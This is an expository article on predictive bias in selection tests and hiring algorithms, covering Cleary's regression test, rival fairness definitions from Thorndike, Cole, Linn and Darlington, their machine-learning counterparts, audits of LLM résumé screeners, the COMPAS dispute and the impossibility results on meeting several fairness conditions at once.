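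These averages depend on the simulation's design, which gave every combination equal weight. The true slope effect averaged 6.8% of the variation in performance, and smaller effects are harder to detect. Under conditions typical of cognitive tests, the statistical test detected a true effect of 1% only 14% of the time, so the 56% figure is too high if real effects are small. The 69% figure is harder to apply to real tests because the slopes also differed in 25 of every 26 combinations behind it, and differing slopes can look like an intercept gap once an employer has screened out low scorers. The figure would be a fair estimate of the exaggeration in published studies only if real slopes differed as much as the simulated ones.

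Aguinis and colleagues also calculated that Rotundo and Sackett's two analyses had a 10% and a 5% chance of detecting slope differences of the size observed. They argued that even small differences matter, since using one regression line for both groups in the first analysis would wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 Black workers. That estimate depends on the gap between correlations of 0.15 and 0.10 being real, but chance could produce a gap that size with 1,212 people in the smaller group (*z* is about 1.7). The data cannot establish that the slopes are equal, but they are also weak evidence that anyone would be wrongly rejected.

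### Replies from employment and college data

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, avoided the flawed intercept test. Their method draws on the arithmetic of the regression lines, which in its simplest form gives:

overprediction = *d*ᵧ − *r* × *d*ₓ

Here *d*ₓ is the gap between the groups' average test scores and *d*ᵧ is the gap between their average performance, both in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between score and performance within a group. If the groups differ by one standard deviation on the test and *r* is 0.3, the test predicts a performance gap of 0.3 standard deviations. The test overpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance if the actual gap is larger than that, and underpredicts it if the gap is smaller. An analyst can take each input from the pooled results of many studies and correct it for known distortions.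 Berry and Zhao found that cognitive tests typically overpredicted Black workers' job performance, both when the slopes differed and when they didn't, and across jobs of varying complexity.

This answers the criticism of the intercept test well, but the result depends on the inputs, as a dispute about Hispanic workers shows. In 2020, Berry and colleagues used pooled estimates and concluded that tests underpredict Hispanic workers' performance by 0.21 standard deviations, which would be bias against them. In *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and Berry used 119 studies with all three inputs for the same workers and instead found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20. Using the same workers is the better design, since a mismatch between samples can reverse the sign of a small difference. However, the two sides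 still disagree about how to correct for low scorers missing from the data, so the direction of any bias remains uncertain.

The largest samples come from colleges. In *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, Mattern and Patterson (2013) used records of over 475,000 students to predict first-year grades from SAT scores and high school grades. They worked for the College Board, which runs the SAT. Depending on the groups and corrections, intercept differences explained an extra 0.4% to 3.2% of the variation in grades, and slope differences explained an extra 0.1% to 1.3%. These figures are all below the 6.8% average in the simulation. The common line overpredicted the grades of Black and Hispanic students and underpredicted those of women.

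In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper (2024) reanalysed Mattern and Patterson's published data, treating each year's intake at each college separately. They compared three models using a measure of fit that penalises every added coefficient. The model with both intercept and slope differences fitted best in all 247 comparisons of Black and White students and all 264 comparisons of Latino and White students. Real slope differences can still change most predictions very little, because the measure shows only which model fits best.

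Researchers also disagree about whether a finding at one institution applies to another. Aguinis and colleagues concluded that predictive bias varied between colleges by more than statistical artefacts could explain. A later study funded by the College Board, *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (Dahlke and Sackett, 2021), combined each student's predictors into one score and found that the usual trends generalised across colleges. An employer with enough data to check for bias in its own jobs has little reason to rely on either conclusion.

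### Whether the performance ratings are fair

All of the employment findings depend on supervisors' ratings being an accurate measure of performance. If supervisors underrate Black workers by 0.2 standard deviations at every level of true performance, a test with no predictive bias would appear to overpredict these workers' performance by 0.2. A test that underpredicted their true performance by 0.1 would appear to overpredict it by 0.1, so the regression would show a bias in their favour when the real bias was against them.

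Prejudice can also affect the slope. If supervisors rarely give one group the highest ratings, however good the work, that group's line will look flatter, and an extra point on the test will seem to predict a smaller gain in performance.

The regression cannot distinguish between these possibilities because its only measure of performance is the rating. Hutchinson and Mitchell make the same point about the SAT, suggesting that it may overpredict Black students' grades because both the test and the grades are biased, the grades more so. The same could be true in employment. The overprediction findings there are sound evidence that Black workers' *ratings* tend to be lower than their test scores predict, but weaker evidence about the quality of their work.

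Ordinary inconsistency in ratings is a separate problem. Aguinis and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.52 for the ratings in Rotundo and Sackett's data, so almost half the variation would be noise. Noise that affects everyone equally does not shift the lines, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

An analyst can repeat the regression with outcomes that depend less on a supervisor's opinion, such as sales, error counts or time in the job. These outcomes can mislead if the groups work under different conditions, for example if one group has poorer sales territories and so sells less. College grades have a similar problem because students take courses of different difficulty, which Aguinis and Culpepper list among the likely causes of predictive bias in colleges. If the regression gives similar results for several outcomes with different weaknesses, those results are more credible.

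### Calibration by group

Machine-learning researchers use almost the same condition under the name *calibration by group*. When the outcome is success or failure, it requires that

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = 0) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = 1)

for every score *r*. If a model rates applicants out of 10, those who get a 7 should succeed equally often in both groups. Cleary's condition is the straight-line version, with average performance in place of the share who succeed. Stricter definitions of calibration also require the score to equal the probability, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 succeed. An LLM's 7 out of 10 is not a probability unless someone has converted it into one, so an auditor should begin with the weaker requirement.

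Fitting a straight line to each group can produce different slopes even when scores relate to performance in the same way in both groups. Suppose performance rises quickly at low scores and levels off at high ones, and the same curve fits both groups. The line fitted to the lower-scoring group will be steeper than the one fitted to the higher-scoring group. The auditor should therefore first plot the average outcome for each group in bands of scores.

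Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, ran Cleary's test on hiring models with each model's prediction in place of the test score. They consider the test suitable even for nonlinear models, because within each group a person who performs better should get a proportionally higher prediction. That assumption is reasonable for a model trained to predict performance, but a general-purpose LLM asked to rate a résumé has had no such training, and its ratings may not rise in proportion to performance.

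### What an audit of an LLM screener needs

For each person, the auditor needs the model's score, a later outcome and a group label. To validate a new traditional test, an employer must usually get people to take it, but an LLM can score old applications from employees whose performance the employer already knows. The employer can also rescore those applications when the model or the prompt changes.

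If scores correlate about 0.3 with performance, an auditor needs roughly 360 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an intercept gap of 0.2 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a slope of 0.3 in one group and 0.2 in the other, the auditor needs about 1,450 per group, or about 5,800 if hiring has already halved the spread of scores among the people with known outcomes. Few employers have that many recent recruits from each group in the same job. Most could at best test for intercept differences, and they would still have no outcomes for the applicants they rejected.

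No known study from 2025 or 2026 compares LLM scores with later job performance separately by group. The closest is *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at Eightfold, which sells hiring software. They took about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and had nine LLMs and the company's own model, Match Score, rate each candidate's fit. They also had the candidates' self-reported race and gender, and a record of whether each candidate had succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job.

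Match Score was more accurate than the LLMs. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate chosen at random, it would rank the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% for the LLMs. Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.96, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for the LLMs.

These results do not show whether the LLMs had predictive bias, because Anzenberg and colleagues broke down only selection rates by group, not accuracy. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 77% of Asian candidates and 66% of Black candidates at or above its cutoff. To interpret that gap, an auditor would need to know whether Asian and Black candidates with the same GPT-4o score succeeded equally often, which can be calculated from the dataset.

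Even then, "success" would mean that an employer had chosen the candidate. If employers discriminated against a group, a model that copied their preferences could pass the test, while a model that judged candidates fairly would seem to overpredict that group's success. If recruiters could also see Match Score when they chose, its accuracy would be partly self-fulfilling.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reject human ratings and past hires as a standard because people's hiring decisions can be wrong and biased. They created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones, so the right choice was known in advance. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs. The method can show whether a model misreads qualifications and whether it does so more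 often for one group. But the candidates are invented, and the correct answer comes from the job advertisement. If the advertisement asks for qualifications that do not matter in the job, a model can score perfectly and still predict performance badly.

Audits that use invented applicants, such as the one in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with its 6,007 real job postings, have no performance outcomes, so they cannot run the regression that tests for predictive bias. Suppose that a model rates group 2 half a standard deviation lower than group 1, and that its scores would correlate 0.3 with performance. The model is then effectively predicting that group 2 will perform 0.15 standard deviations worse. If the two groups would perform equally well, the model underpredicts group 2's performance. If the true gap is 0.15, its predictions are right on average, and if the gap is 0.3, it overpredicts group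 2's performance. The scores are identical in all three cases, and without outcomes the auditor cannot estimate the correlation either.

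## Rival definitions of fair selection

A test can meet Cleary's definition and still give capable applicants from one group a much smaller chance of a job. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, worked through a case that Robert Thorndike had used in 1971. An employer has 100 jobs for 400 majority and 100 minority applicants. The minority group averages one standard deviation lower on the test but only half a standard deviation lower in job performance. One regression line fits both groups, so the test has no predictive bias. If the employer hires the 100 highest scorers, it takes 23.9% of majority applicants and 4.5% of minority applicants, although 50% of majority applicants and 31% of minority applicants would succeed in the job. More than a third of the majority applicants who would succeed get a job, compared with about a tenth of the minority applicants who would.

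This happens because the test predicts performance imperfectly, so the groups differ more in scores than in performance. An employer who hires the top scorers reproduces the larger gap.

### Fairness of a test and fairness of its use

Thorndike concluded that people should judge how an employer uses test scores, not the scores themselves. An employer could then treat two groups fairly even if their regression lines differed, by setting a different cutoff for each. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that the field was split on this point. Cleary and Richard Darlington treated fairness as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn treated it as a property of the test's use and mostly took the test as given.

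Cleary worked at the Educational Testing Service, which may help explain the difference. The service made tests for many institutions, and a test maker cannot know in advance who will apply to each one or how many places it will have. An employer knows both, and it can change a cutoff much more easily than it can rewrite a test.

Ronald Flaugher's *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (1973), a non-technical guide, applied "fair" to the way an institution uses a test and "test bias" mostly to the content of the questions. If a test scores everyone in one group five points too low, the test is biased, but an employer that lowers that group's cutoff by five points will make the same decisions as it would with an unbiased test.

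### Definitions based on an applicant's chance of success

In 1966 Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal probabilities of success on the job unequal probabilities of getting it. For any two applicants *i* and *j*, fairness therefore means that:

if P(*Y*ᵢ = 1) = P(*Y*ⱼ = 1), then P(*D*ᵢ = 1) = P(*D*ⱼ = 1)

Groups do not appear in the formula. The difficulty, as Guion recognised, is that nobody can observe a probability of success, so an employer has to estimate it with a statistical model.

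Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned the idea into a rule for setting cutoffs in 1971. The applicant who only just qualifies should have the same chance of success in every group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *c*, *A*) is equal across groups, where *c* is each group's own cutoff

They reasoned that a regression line gives only average performance, while an employer's risk also depends on how widely people scatter around the line. Suppose a job requires a performance rating of 50, and the employer wants every recruit to have at least a 70% chance of reaching it. An applicant needs a predicted rating of about 55 if ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 10, and about 58 if the standard deviation is 16.

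Cole called this the "employer's model" and objected to its effect on applicants. When a test predicts poorly for one group, the employer raises that group's cutoff, so a weakness in the test puts those applicants at a disadvantage.

### Definitions based on group rates

Thorndike's own proposal, the constant ratio, was that selection rates should be proportional to base rates:

P(*D* = 1 | *A*) / P(*Y* = 1 | *A*) is equal across groups

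Under Thorndike's definition, if 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the employer should select from the two groups at rates in the ratio 50 to 80. In the case with 100 jobs, this means hiring 13.3% of minority applicants and 21.6% of majority applicants. Thorndike wanted to stop an imperfect test from reducing a group's share of the jobs below its share of the people who could do them.

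The constant ratio has two weaknesses. It concerns only how many people the employer selects from each group, so an employer could meet it by choosing them at random. It can also give a different result when applied to rejections, as Cahan and Gamliel point out in *Definition and measurement of selection bias*. If the employer selects 300 and 200 people from the earlier example's two groups of 1,000, which have base rates of 60% and 40%, the ratio of selections to potential successes is 0.5 in both groups. But the ratio of rejections to potential failures is 700/400 = 1.75 in group 1 and 800/600 = 1.33 in group 2. Cahan and Gamliel suggest comparing differences instead of ratios.

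Cole's definition, published in a journal in 1973, starts from the applicants who could do the job:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A*) is equal across groups

Cole argued that capable applicants deserve the same chance of selection whatever their group. The institution then bears the burden of poor prediction. If its test predicts poorly for minority applicants, it must select more of them rather than fewer. In the case with 100 jobs, the employer would hire 16.4% of minority applicants and 20.9% of majority applicants, including 32% of the capable applicants in each group.

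Cole also argued that employers would lose little. In five hypothetical cases, the largest drops in the share of recruits who succeed were from 88% under the employer's model to 81%, and from 81% to 75%. However, minority applicants made up only a fifth of the pool in these cases, so changing their cutoff could not change the overall success rate much. The calculation also treats everyone above the pass mark as equally good, though Cole accepted that employers often care about degrees of success.

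Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, set out the condition that suits an employer looking back at its recruits:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *A*) is equal across groups

Linn described this condition without advocating it, and credited it to Guion and to Einhorn and Bass. Hutchinson and Mitchell consider the credit a mistake. Einhorn and Bass's condition concerns applicants at the cutoff, while Linn's concerns everyone above it. Two groups can have the same risk of failure at the cutoff but different success rates above it if one group has more very high scorers.

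In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined what happens when a definition must also hold for the people on the other side of the decision. They considered two pairs of conditions:

- Cole's condition together with its converse, that P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 0, *A*) is equal across groups. Applicants who would fail then have the same chance of rejection in each group.
- Linn's condition together with its converse, that P(*Y* = 0 | *D* = 0, *A*) is equal across groups. Rejected applicants are then equally likely to have been poor prospects.

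Petersen and Novick recommended neither pair because, they argued, each requires unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that this argument relies on the false assumption that Cole's condition and its converse can hold together only if base rates are equal. For example, if the test in the worked example passed 300 of the 400 capable applicants in group 2 and 225 of the other 600, both rates would match group 1's despite the different base rates.

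Petersen and Novick wanted employers to put a value on each combination of decision and outcome, including the social value of reducing disadvantage, and then choose the cutoffs with the highest expected total value.

### Darlington's four correlations

In 1971, Darlington compared definitions of fair selection by writing them in a common form. Each definition specifies how strongly scores may correlate with group membership, *ρ*(*A*,*R*), given how strongly performance correlates with group membership, *ρ*(*A*,*Y*), and with scores, *ρ*(*R*,*Y*). The last column assumes that *ρ*(*A*,*Y*) is 0.2 and *ρ*(*R*,*Y*) is 0.5, ignoring signs.

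| Darlington's definition | Fair value of *ρ*(*A*,*R*) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary's) | *ρ*(*A*,*Y*) / *ρ*(*R*,*Y*) | 0.40 |
| 2 (Thorndike's) | *ρ*(*A*,*Y*) | 0.20 |
| 3 | *ρ*(*A*,*Y*) × *ρ*(*R*,*Y*) | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Definition 3 follows from the idea that group membership should be related to scores only through performance. Cole later noted that the equal-opportunity condition satisfies it. Definition 4 allows no correlation between group and score.

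The table shows that as a test gets worse at predicting performance, Cleary's definition permits a larger gap in scores, while definition 3 permits a smaller one. If *ρ*(*R*,*Y*) fell to 0.1, Cleary's definition would require a correlation of 2, which is impossible, so no test that weak could be fair under it. Thorndike's definition always falls between the other two because it is their geometric mean, and Darlington warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

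Darlington rejected all four definitions as standards and proposed instead that an employer state how much performance it would give up to select someone from a particular group. If it would give up five rating points, then a minority applicant with an expected rating of 60 is as desirable as a majority applicant with an expected rating of 65. The best test is the one that correlates most highly with performance after this adjustment. If the employer would give up nothing, the method is the same as Cleary's. Darlington didn't specify what the number should be, but stating it makes the employer's value judgement visible.

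### Four cutoffs for the same group

The table below shows the trade-offs of each choice for the two groups of 1,000. The employer keeps group 1's cutoff where it was and lowers group 2's in steps, selecting 320, 400, 450 or 600 people from group 2. Bold marks the measure on which the two groups match.

| | Group 1 | Group 2: 320 | Group 2: 400 | Group 2: 450 | Group 2: 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
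| Selected, succeed | 450 | 240 | 280 | 300 | 350 |
| Selected, fail | 150 | 80 | 120 | 150 | 250 |
| Rejected, would have succeeded | 150 | 160 | 120 | 100 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value (Linn) | 75% | **75%** | 70% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Selection rate / base rate (Thorndike) | 1.00 | 0.80 | **1.00** | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| True positive rate (Cole) | 75% | 60% | 70% | **75%** | 87.5% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 32% | 40% | 45% | **60%** |
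| False positive rate | 37.5% | 13.3% | 20% | 25% | 41.7% |

At the original cutoff, which selects 320 people, capable applicants in group 2 have a 60% chance of selection, compared with 75% in group 1. Applying Thorndike's ratio narrows that gap to five percentage points by selecting 80 more people, of whom 40 succeed and 40 fail.

Hiring 450 people from group 2 satisfies Cole's condition. The additional 50 recruits include 20 who succeed, and a third of group 2's recruits would now fail, compared with a quarter of group 1's. The impact ratio is 0.75, so an employer that followed Cole would still fall short of the four-fifths rule of thumb.

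Equal selection rates require another 150 recruits from group 2, of whom 50 succeed. Under Cole's definition, selection is then unfair to capable applicants in group 1, because they have a 75% chance of being selected, while capable applicants in group 2 have an 87.5% chance.

No column satisfies either of Petersen and Novick's pairs of conditions. At 450 the true positive rates match but the false positive rates do not. At 320 the positive predictive values match, but 76% of the rejected people in group 2 would have failed, compared with 62.5% in group 1. The table doesn't show whether Einhorn and Bass's condition is met, because it gives no success rate for people exactly at a cutoff.

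The total number of recruits rises from 920 to 1,200 across the four columns. An employer with a fixed number of jobs would have to raise group 1's cutoff as it lowered group 2's, and some capable applicants from group 1 would no longer be selected. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits US employers from setting separate cutoffs by race or sex, but they can still use the definitions to compare tests.

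To check Thorndike's or Cole's condition, a real employer would also have to estimate how many of the people it rejected would have succeeded.

None of these calculations shows which column is fair. A November 1978 simulation study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, listed among its *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, compared three of the models. It concluded that the choice of model had to remain subjective and depend on the testing agency's own fairness goals and further federal guidance.

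### The machine-learning counterparts

Machine-learning researchers sort many fairness criteria into three conditions, in which the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of":

- **Independence**, *D* ⊥ *A*: knowing an applicant's group does not help to predict the decision.
- **Separation**, *D* ⊥ *A* | *Y*: the group does not help to predict the decision once we know whether the applicant would succeed.
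- **Sufficiency**, *Y* ⊥ *A* | *D*: the group does not help to predict success once we know the decision.

Researchers also apply each condition to the score *R* in place of the decision *D*. The correspondence with the older definitions is as follows:

| Older definition | Machine-learning counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Guion | Individual fairness (similar people get similar treatment) | Special case, with similarity measured by chance of success |
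| Cleary; Darlington 1 | Sufficiency, for scores | Under normal distributions |
| Einhorn and Bass | Sufficiency, for scores | Partial: at the cutoff only |
| Thorndike; Darlington 2 | None | None |
| Darlington 3 | Separation, for scores | Under normal distributions |
| Darlington 4 | Demographic parity (independence), for scores | Under normal distributions |
| Cole | Equal opportunity | Exact |
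| Linn | Predictive parity | Exact |
| Petersen and Novick, Cole's condition and converse | Equalized odds (separation) | Exact |
| Petersen and Novick, Linn's condition and converse | Sufficiency, for decisions | Exact |

The table follows Hutchinson and Mitchell, whose text and summary table disagree in two places. In the text, they call Cole's condition and its converse "sufficiency", but in the table they use "separation". "Separation" is correct because the formulas compare decisions among people with the same outcome *Y*. They also pair Darlington's definition 2 with independence in the text, but their table correctly gives it no counterpart, since that definition permits a correlation between group and score whenever performance differs between the groups.

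The condition about normal distributions matters because a correlation captures only part of the relationship between two variables. Suppose scores in both groups are normally distributed with an average of 60, but the standard deviation is 5 in the first group and 10 in the second. The correlation between group and score is zero, which satisfies Darlington's definition 4. Yet a cutoff of 70 would select about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second, which is far from demographic parity. With two groups, the correlational definitions are reliable substitutes only if the distributions are normal and have the same spread in each group.

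Thorndike's ratio has no counterpart in machine learning because it compares two overall rates, without matching people on either the decision or the outcome. The most similar techniques hold the share of positive predictions to a target.

### What an auditor has to settle first

Like the maker of a test, an LLM vendor does not know which applicants each employer will have or where each employer will set its cutoff. Before an auditor can apply any of the group definitions, someone has to specify the decision, the threshold, the population and what counts as success.

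It is often unclear what counts as the decision, *D*. An LLM may return a score, a ranked list or a paragraph of comments for a recruiter to read. The auditor could treat either the model's recommendation or the recruiter's invitation to interview as *D*, and the two can give different results. In a ranking, one applicant's place depends on who else applied, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that standard evaluations assume each decision can be assessed separately. Marshall Jones described a condition in 1973 that fits rankings better. It requires a group to have the same share of the top *n* places by score as it has of the top *n* by later performance.

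The threshold affects the other measures as well as the impact ratio. Suppose an LLM rates 200 applicants from each of two groups as 3 (strong), 2 (possible) or 1 (weak), and that half of each group would succeed:

| Rating | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: would succeed | Group 2: applicants | Group 2: would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 32 | 130 | 50 |

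An employer that interviews only applicants rated 3 selects 20% of each group, including 32% of the capable applicants in each group. Of the people it selects, 80% would succeed. The ratings pass every test in the four-cutoff table.

If the employer also interviews applicants rated 2, it selects 50% of group 1 and 35% of group 2. The impact ratio drops to 0.70, and the true positive rates become 68% and 50%. The positive predictive values no longer match either, at 68% and 71%. Of the definitions with a cutoff, only Einhorn and Bass's is still met, because 60% of the applicants rated 2 would succeed in each group. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that developers sometimes train models to be fair at a default threshold such as 0.5, but employers may use a different one.

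A change in the population can have a similar effect. When 450 people are selected from group 2 in the earlier example, the test passes 75% of the group's capable applicants and 25% of the rest. Suppose a better job advertisement raises the share of capable applicants from 40% to 60% and these pass rates stay the same. Group 2's positive predictive value then rises from 67% to 82%, exceeding group 1's 75%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even a result for the right applicants may not reveal unfairness in how people came to apply.

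The auditor must also decide what counts as success, which could be a satisfactory rating, a year in the job or merely an offer. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that a suitable choice of acceptable performance can make any gap in selection rates satisfy the constant ratio, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed.

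Suppose performance is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and group 2 averages half a standard deviation lower. If success means reaching group 1's average, 50% of group 1 and 31% of group 2 succeed, so Thorndike's definition requires an impact ratio of 0.62. The required ratio falls to 0.42 if the bar for success is one standard deviation higher, and rises to 0.82 if the bar is one standard deviation lower. An employer could therefore justify almost any result by choosing the bar after seeing the selection rates, so the auditor should fix the definition of success first.

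## Why the definitions cannot all be met at once

An auditor who has settled what counts as success still has to choose a definition of fairness, because the main definitions are usually incompatible. Darlington proved this for correlations in 1971, and computer scientists proved similar results for scores and yes-or-no decisions in 2016 and 2017.

### Darlington's proof

Darlington's four definitions usually call for four different correlations between group and score. A test has only one, so it can then satisfy at most one of the definitions. The size of the conflict depends on how well the test predicts performance. The table below again assumes that group membership correlates 0.2 with performance:

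| Correlation between score and performance | Definition 1 (Cleary) | Definition 2 (Thorndike) | Definition 3 | Definition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 (impossible) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The second and third values are each the one to their left multiplied by the correlation between score and performance. The first three values can therefore be equal only if that correlation is 1, meaning the test predicts perfectly, or if all three are zero, meaning the groups do not differ in performance. Definition 4 agrees with the others only when the groups do not differ in performance. Cleary's definition cannot be met when scores correlate less strongly with performance than group membership does, which in this case means a correlation below 0.2.

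Hutchinson and Mitchell observe that a single formula covers the first three definitions and all those between them: *ρ*(*A*,*Y*) × *ρ*(*R*,*Y*)^*λ*, where *λ* is −1 for Cleary's definition, 0 for Thorndike's and 1 for definition 3. An employer could choose a compromise such as *λ* = 0.5, but the formula provides no basis for preferring one value to another.

### The conflict between error rates and predictive values

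The version for yes-or-no decisions needs only the definitions of the rates. Suppose a share *p* of a group would succeed. The true positives are then *p* × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate, and the false positives are (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected people who succeed, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

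FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the worked example with two groups of 1,000, the base rates are 60% and 40%, and the positive predictive value is 75% in both groups:

- Group 1: (0.6/0.4) × (0.25/0.75) × 0.75 = 37.5%
- Group 2: (0.4/0.6) × (0.25/0.75) × 0.60 = 13.3%

Both results match the table. Suppose a better test raised group 2's true positive rate to 75% and kept the group's positive predictive value at 75%. It would select 300 of the 400 capable applicants and 100 of the other 600, for a false positive rate of 16.7%. Group 1's rate is still 37.5%. When two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate, the last two terms of the equation are identical, so the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their values of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 2.25 here.

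The employer can equalise any two of the three rates, but doing so may have serious drawbacks. If it kept the positive predictive values at 75% and lowered group 1's false positive rate to group 2's 13.3%, group 1's true positive rate would have to fall from 75% to 27%. If it instead gave group 2 the same true and false positive rates as group 1, only 57% of group 2's recruits would succeed.

### The COMPAS dispute

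The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as low risk about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that defendants rated as high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups.

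*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the equation above to show that both claims were accurate. In its data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. With those base rates, equal predictive values and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the predictive value at 59%, would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders.

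Differences in age, sex, criminal record and current charge explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants before adjusting for these factors and 1.7 times as high afterwards.

Chouldechova also showed that if everyone rated as high risk gets a longer sentence, the average extra punishment for people who would not have reoffended is proportional to their false positive rate. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months and two groups' false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate get an average of 2.4 months more than those in the other group. In hiring, a false positive benefits the person who gets it, at least at first. The group with the higher base rate still tends to have a higher false positive rate, so a larger share of its weak applicants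 get jobs.

### The proof for scores

Many procedures produce a score and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions on such scores:

- **Calibration within groups** (the stricter form of calibration described earlier): in each group, a score equals the probability of success.
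- **Balance for the positive class**: people who would succeed have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class**: people who would fail have the same average score in each group.

If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let *y* be the average score of people who would succeed and *x* that of people who would fail. Then for each group:

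(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same for both groups. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the equations are 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.6 and 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone who would succeed must score 1 and everyone who would fail must score 0. Any two unequal base rates give the same solution. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

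The proof holds however the scores are produced, whether by an interviewer or an algorithm, and even if the scorer knows each applicant's group. Employers therefore cannot avoid the conflict by replacing an LLM with a recruiter or by giving the model each applicant's race.

### Whether the premises hold in practice

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions, but they do not guarantee it. In the earlier example of an LLM that rated applicants from 1 to 3, half of each group would have succeeded, yet interviewing everyone rated 2 or 3 gave a true positive rate of 68% for one group and 50% for the other. The easiest way to meet Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions is to give everyone the same score, but that would not help an employer choose between applicants. Base rates in hiring also depend on who applies and where the employer sets the bar for success, so a gap between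 groups is not always fixed.

A procedure whose scores correlate about 0.3 with performance cannot predict perfectly, but even a perfect predictor would not satisfy every definition. It would select 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, for an impact ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

The premise of exact equality is easier to challenge, because few auditors would object to a gap of one percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small gaps in true positive rates (which they express as false negative rates), false positive rates and predictive values. They found that with a margin of five percentage points, all three conditions could often hold together when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20.

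They also looked for such cases in five real datasets, including exam results, loan defaults and diabetes diagnoses. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a grouping such as sex or race, a computer program searched for a set of people whose selection would bring all three rates within the margin. It succeeded for 29, though in some cases only for certain numbers of people selected. Base rates near 50% helped. A 21-point gap between racial groups in long travel times, an outcome 54% of people had overall, was manageable. An 18-point gap between rural and urban students in a German exam, where only 11% of students had the outcome, was not.

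This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that approximate versions of their conditions require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. With a margin of five points, "approximately" can cover a fairly large gap. But the program in the experiment had data on every outcome in advance. The experiment therefore showed that suitable selections existed, but not that an employer could find them from application forms. Bell and colleagues leave that problem open.

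In the worked example, if group 1's rates stayed the same and group 2's predictive value and true positive rate differed from them by the full margin, at 70% and 80%, group 2's false positive rate would be 23%, almost 15 points below group 1's. A much more accurate test could keep the differences in all three rates within the margin. It might select 450 capable and 50 other applicants from group 1, and 320 capable and 56 other applicants from group 2. The true positive rates would then be 75% and 80%, the false positive rates 12.5% and 9.3%, and the predictive values 90% and 85%.

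A margin in percentage points can also hide large differences when an employer selects very few people. Suppose group 1 has 600 capable applicants and group 2 has 400. The employer hires 20 people from group 1, 15 of whom succeed, and four from group 2, three of whom succeed. The predictive values are equal, and the true positive rates of 2.5% and 0.75% are less than two points apart. But capable applicants in group 1 are more than three times as likely to get a job. Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people made it easier to meet the conditions, and attributed this to greater accuracy among the top scorers. Another reason may be that both groups' rates shrink towards zero, so an auditor should check ratios as well as differences.

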